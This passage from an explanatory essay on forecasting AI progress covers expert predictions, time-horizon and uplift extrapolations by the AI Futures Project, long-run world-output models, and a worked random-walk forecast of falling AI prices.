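Expert panels have also underestimated progress. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records on general questions, gave it 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google reached that standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was still substantially underestimating progress.

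Forecasters have also guessed too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that they overestimated that year's benchmark results. On at least one mathematics benchmark, people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict faster gains than those who expected it later.

Extrapolating AI trends also assumes that their causes will continue. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) that growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in training computation. Suppose horizons double every four months while computation grows 4x a year. Horizons would then take 15 months to grow from 12 hours to a month of work (about 167 hours). If computation grew only 2x a year, its logarithmic growth rate would be halved, and the same progress would take 30 months.

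Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that current growth in computing, investment and energy use could continue until 2030. The most credible reasons for a slowdown are a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power.

The type of task also matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% time horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are cheap to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, the predicted horizon is only hours or days.

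### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The group's original model extrapolated METR's time horizons, but nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need.

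In August 2026 the group added two other methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on uplift, which is how much faster engineers work with AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes a simple version of the uplift method:

months until an automated coder = doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1)/(current uplift − 1)]

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI currently makes engineers 2 times as fast, that an automated coder requires a 20x speedup, and that the gain (the speedup minus one) doubles every five months. The gain must rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in about May 2028. If AI currently makes engineers only 1.2 times as fast, the date moves to about May 2029.

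Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the August forecasts were slightly earlier still.

The AI Futures Project also compared actual progress with its earlier scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), and estimated that quantitative progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August the estimate was 70–90%. If progress continues at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028.

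Kokotajlo is somewhat more confident because the methods give similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and they acknowledge they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. Their forecasts also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments or companies deliberately slowed it down, a late arrival would not show the forecasts were wrong.

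### Extrapolating world output

World output has a much longer record than computing, though the early figures are very rough. Robin Hanson's 2000 paper *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* divides history into hunting, farming and industry, with output growing about a hundred times as fast in each period as in the one before. Hanson suggested that another period might begin within a century, with output doubling in days. His suggestion extrapolates from only two transitions, so it is very weak evidence about a third.

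David Roodman's 2020 report *Modeling the Human Trajectory* fits a curve in which growth speeds up as output rises, because a larger economy can support more people and more research. Such a curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's median estimate of that date was 2047, though he did not mean that output would literally become infinite.

Earlier forecasts of this type have failed. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams predicted in 1909 that technological progress would accelerate towards infinity by 2025. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve to world population, and the curve reached infinity in November 2026. Population growth started to slow by the end of the 1960s, as families had fewer children.

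That slowdown broke the feedback loop in which more output supported more people, who produced more ideas. In a 2021 report, Davidson argued that AI could restore the loop, because an economy can build more AI workers as it grows. He gave a probability of more than 10% that world output would grow by over 30% a year at some point this century.

Nordhaus looked for signs that such an acceleration had begun. In one of his simulations, technical progress makes capital 10% more productive each year, and firms can replace labour with information capital fairly easily. Capital's share of income then rises, and economic growth gradually rises with it. Only two of the predicted signs matched the data, and they implied that growth would take a century or more to exceed 20% a year, according to a passage quoted on the blog Overcoming Bias. Anyone can repeat these tests as new data come in, which makes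 them more useful than a curve fitted to thousands of years of rough estimates.

He also expected supercomputers to reach 10^18 calculations a second, his upper estimate for a human brain, by 2017. Frontier became the first machine officially confirmed to reach that speed in 2022. One reader of the blog objected that his growth model ignored this hardware trend. But cheaper computing raises growth only if people keep spending enough on it, so the hardware trend alone would not have improved his forecast of output.

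### AI as a normal technology

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will take decades to arrive. Researchers first have to invent better methods, companies have to turn them into products, and people have to learn to use them. Organisations then have to change how they work, as factories did after electrification. Inventing methods faster doesn't necessarily speed up the later steps.

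Economy-wide productivity so far shows little clear effect from AI, as they would expect. But Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project, so at least some customers are adopting AI very quickly. A forecast about decades is hard to test after a year and a half.

In 2024, the economist Daron Acemoglu made the more precise forecast that AI would raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reconstructs the calculation. Language models could affect about 20% of tasks, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would cut the cost of these tasks by about 15%, raising productivity in them by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives a gain of about 0.8% for the whole economy.

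### Tasks that AI cannot do yet

Erdil objects that this estimate covers only better versions of existing language models. A 2016 article on what AI could and could not do listed none of the abilities that seemed most important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions. A forecaster who had projected progress on the abilities in that list would have missed most of what came next.

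Erdil thinks extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For other tasks, he would start from the human brain, which shows that a certain amount of computation and data is enough to do them if the algorithms are good. Evolution found the brain's algorithms using at most about 10^45 calculations. AI developers may have used up to 10^30 so far, and Erdil expects that total to grow 1,000-fold by 2030. If every power of ten between 10^30 and 10^45 is equally likely to be enough, developers have a 3 in 15, or 20%, chance of finding good enough algorithms by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, though he thinks the true probability is significantly higher.

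His objection applies to AI prices, because a threshold price exists only for scores that some model has already reached. His alternative is much less convincing. It treats 15 powers of ten as equally likely, which mostly reflects ignorance, and its comparison with evolution has the same weaknesses as Cotra's.

### A worked forecast of AI prices

Farmer and Lafond's random-walk formula can turn the price trend for existing abilities into a forecast with a margin of error. As an illustration, suppose the price of a fixed benchmark score has fallen 13x a year for 3.5 years and its yearly volatility is 0.8. The central forecast for the next three years is a fall of 13 × 13 × 13, or about 2,200 times. With independent shocks, the variance is:

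0.8² × (3 + 3²/3.5) = 3.57

The standard deviation is 1.89, so the 95% band extends 3.70 in natural logs, or a factor of about 40, in each direction. The band runs from a 54-fold fall to an 89,000-fold fall.

The volatility is an assumption, close to the 0.83 for DNA sequencing, because 3.5 years of data are too few to measure it. Extending Farmer and Lafond's relationship between volatility and rate of improvement to AI would give a volatility of almost 2 and a band running from a fourfold price rise to a 20-million-fold fall. This extrapolation is doubtful because AI's rate is far outside their data, but it shows how much the band depends on the assumed volatility.

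A forecaster could also combine the trend with a historical prior. Suppose she expects a new technology to have a log rate of 0.61, like DNA sequencing, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The uncertainty in AI's measured rate is 0.8/√3.5, or 0.43. If she weights each rate by the inverse of its variance, AI's record gets 58% of the weight and the combined log rate is 1.74, or 5.7x a year.

| Assumptions | Central fall over three years | 95% band |
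|---|---|---|
| AI's own trend, independent shocks | 2,200x | 54x to 89,000x |
| AI's own trend, shocks partly carry over (θ = 0.63) | 2,200x | 24x to 200,000x |
| Trend combined with historical prior, independent shocks | 180x | 7x to 5,100x |

The prior lowers the central forecast by a factor of 12. A wider prior, with a standard deviation of 1, would lower it only to about 890x.

The decline in prices may also keep slowing as a score gets older. If prices kept falling 4.7x a year, the rate Roodman and Emberson found for two-year-old scores, they would fall about 100-fold over the next three years. If the log rate of decline instead kept shrinking as quickly as it did in the first two years, prices would fall only 11-fold, and a task that costs $1 today would cost about 9 cents in three years. It would cost a twentieth of a cent if prices kept falling 13x a year.
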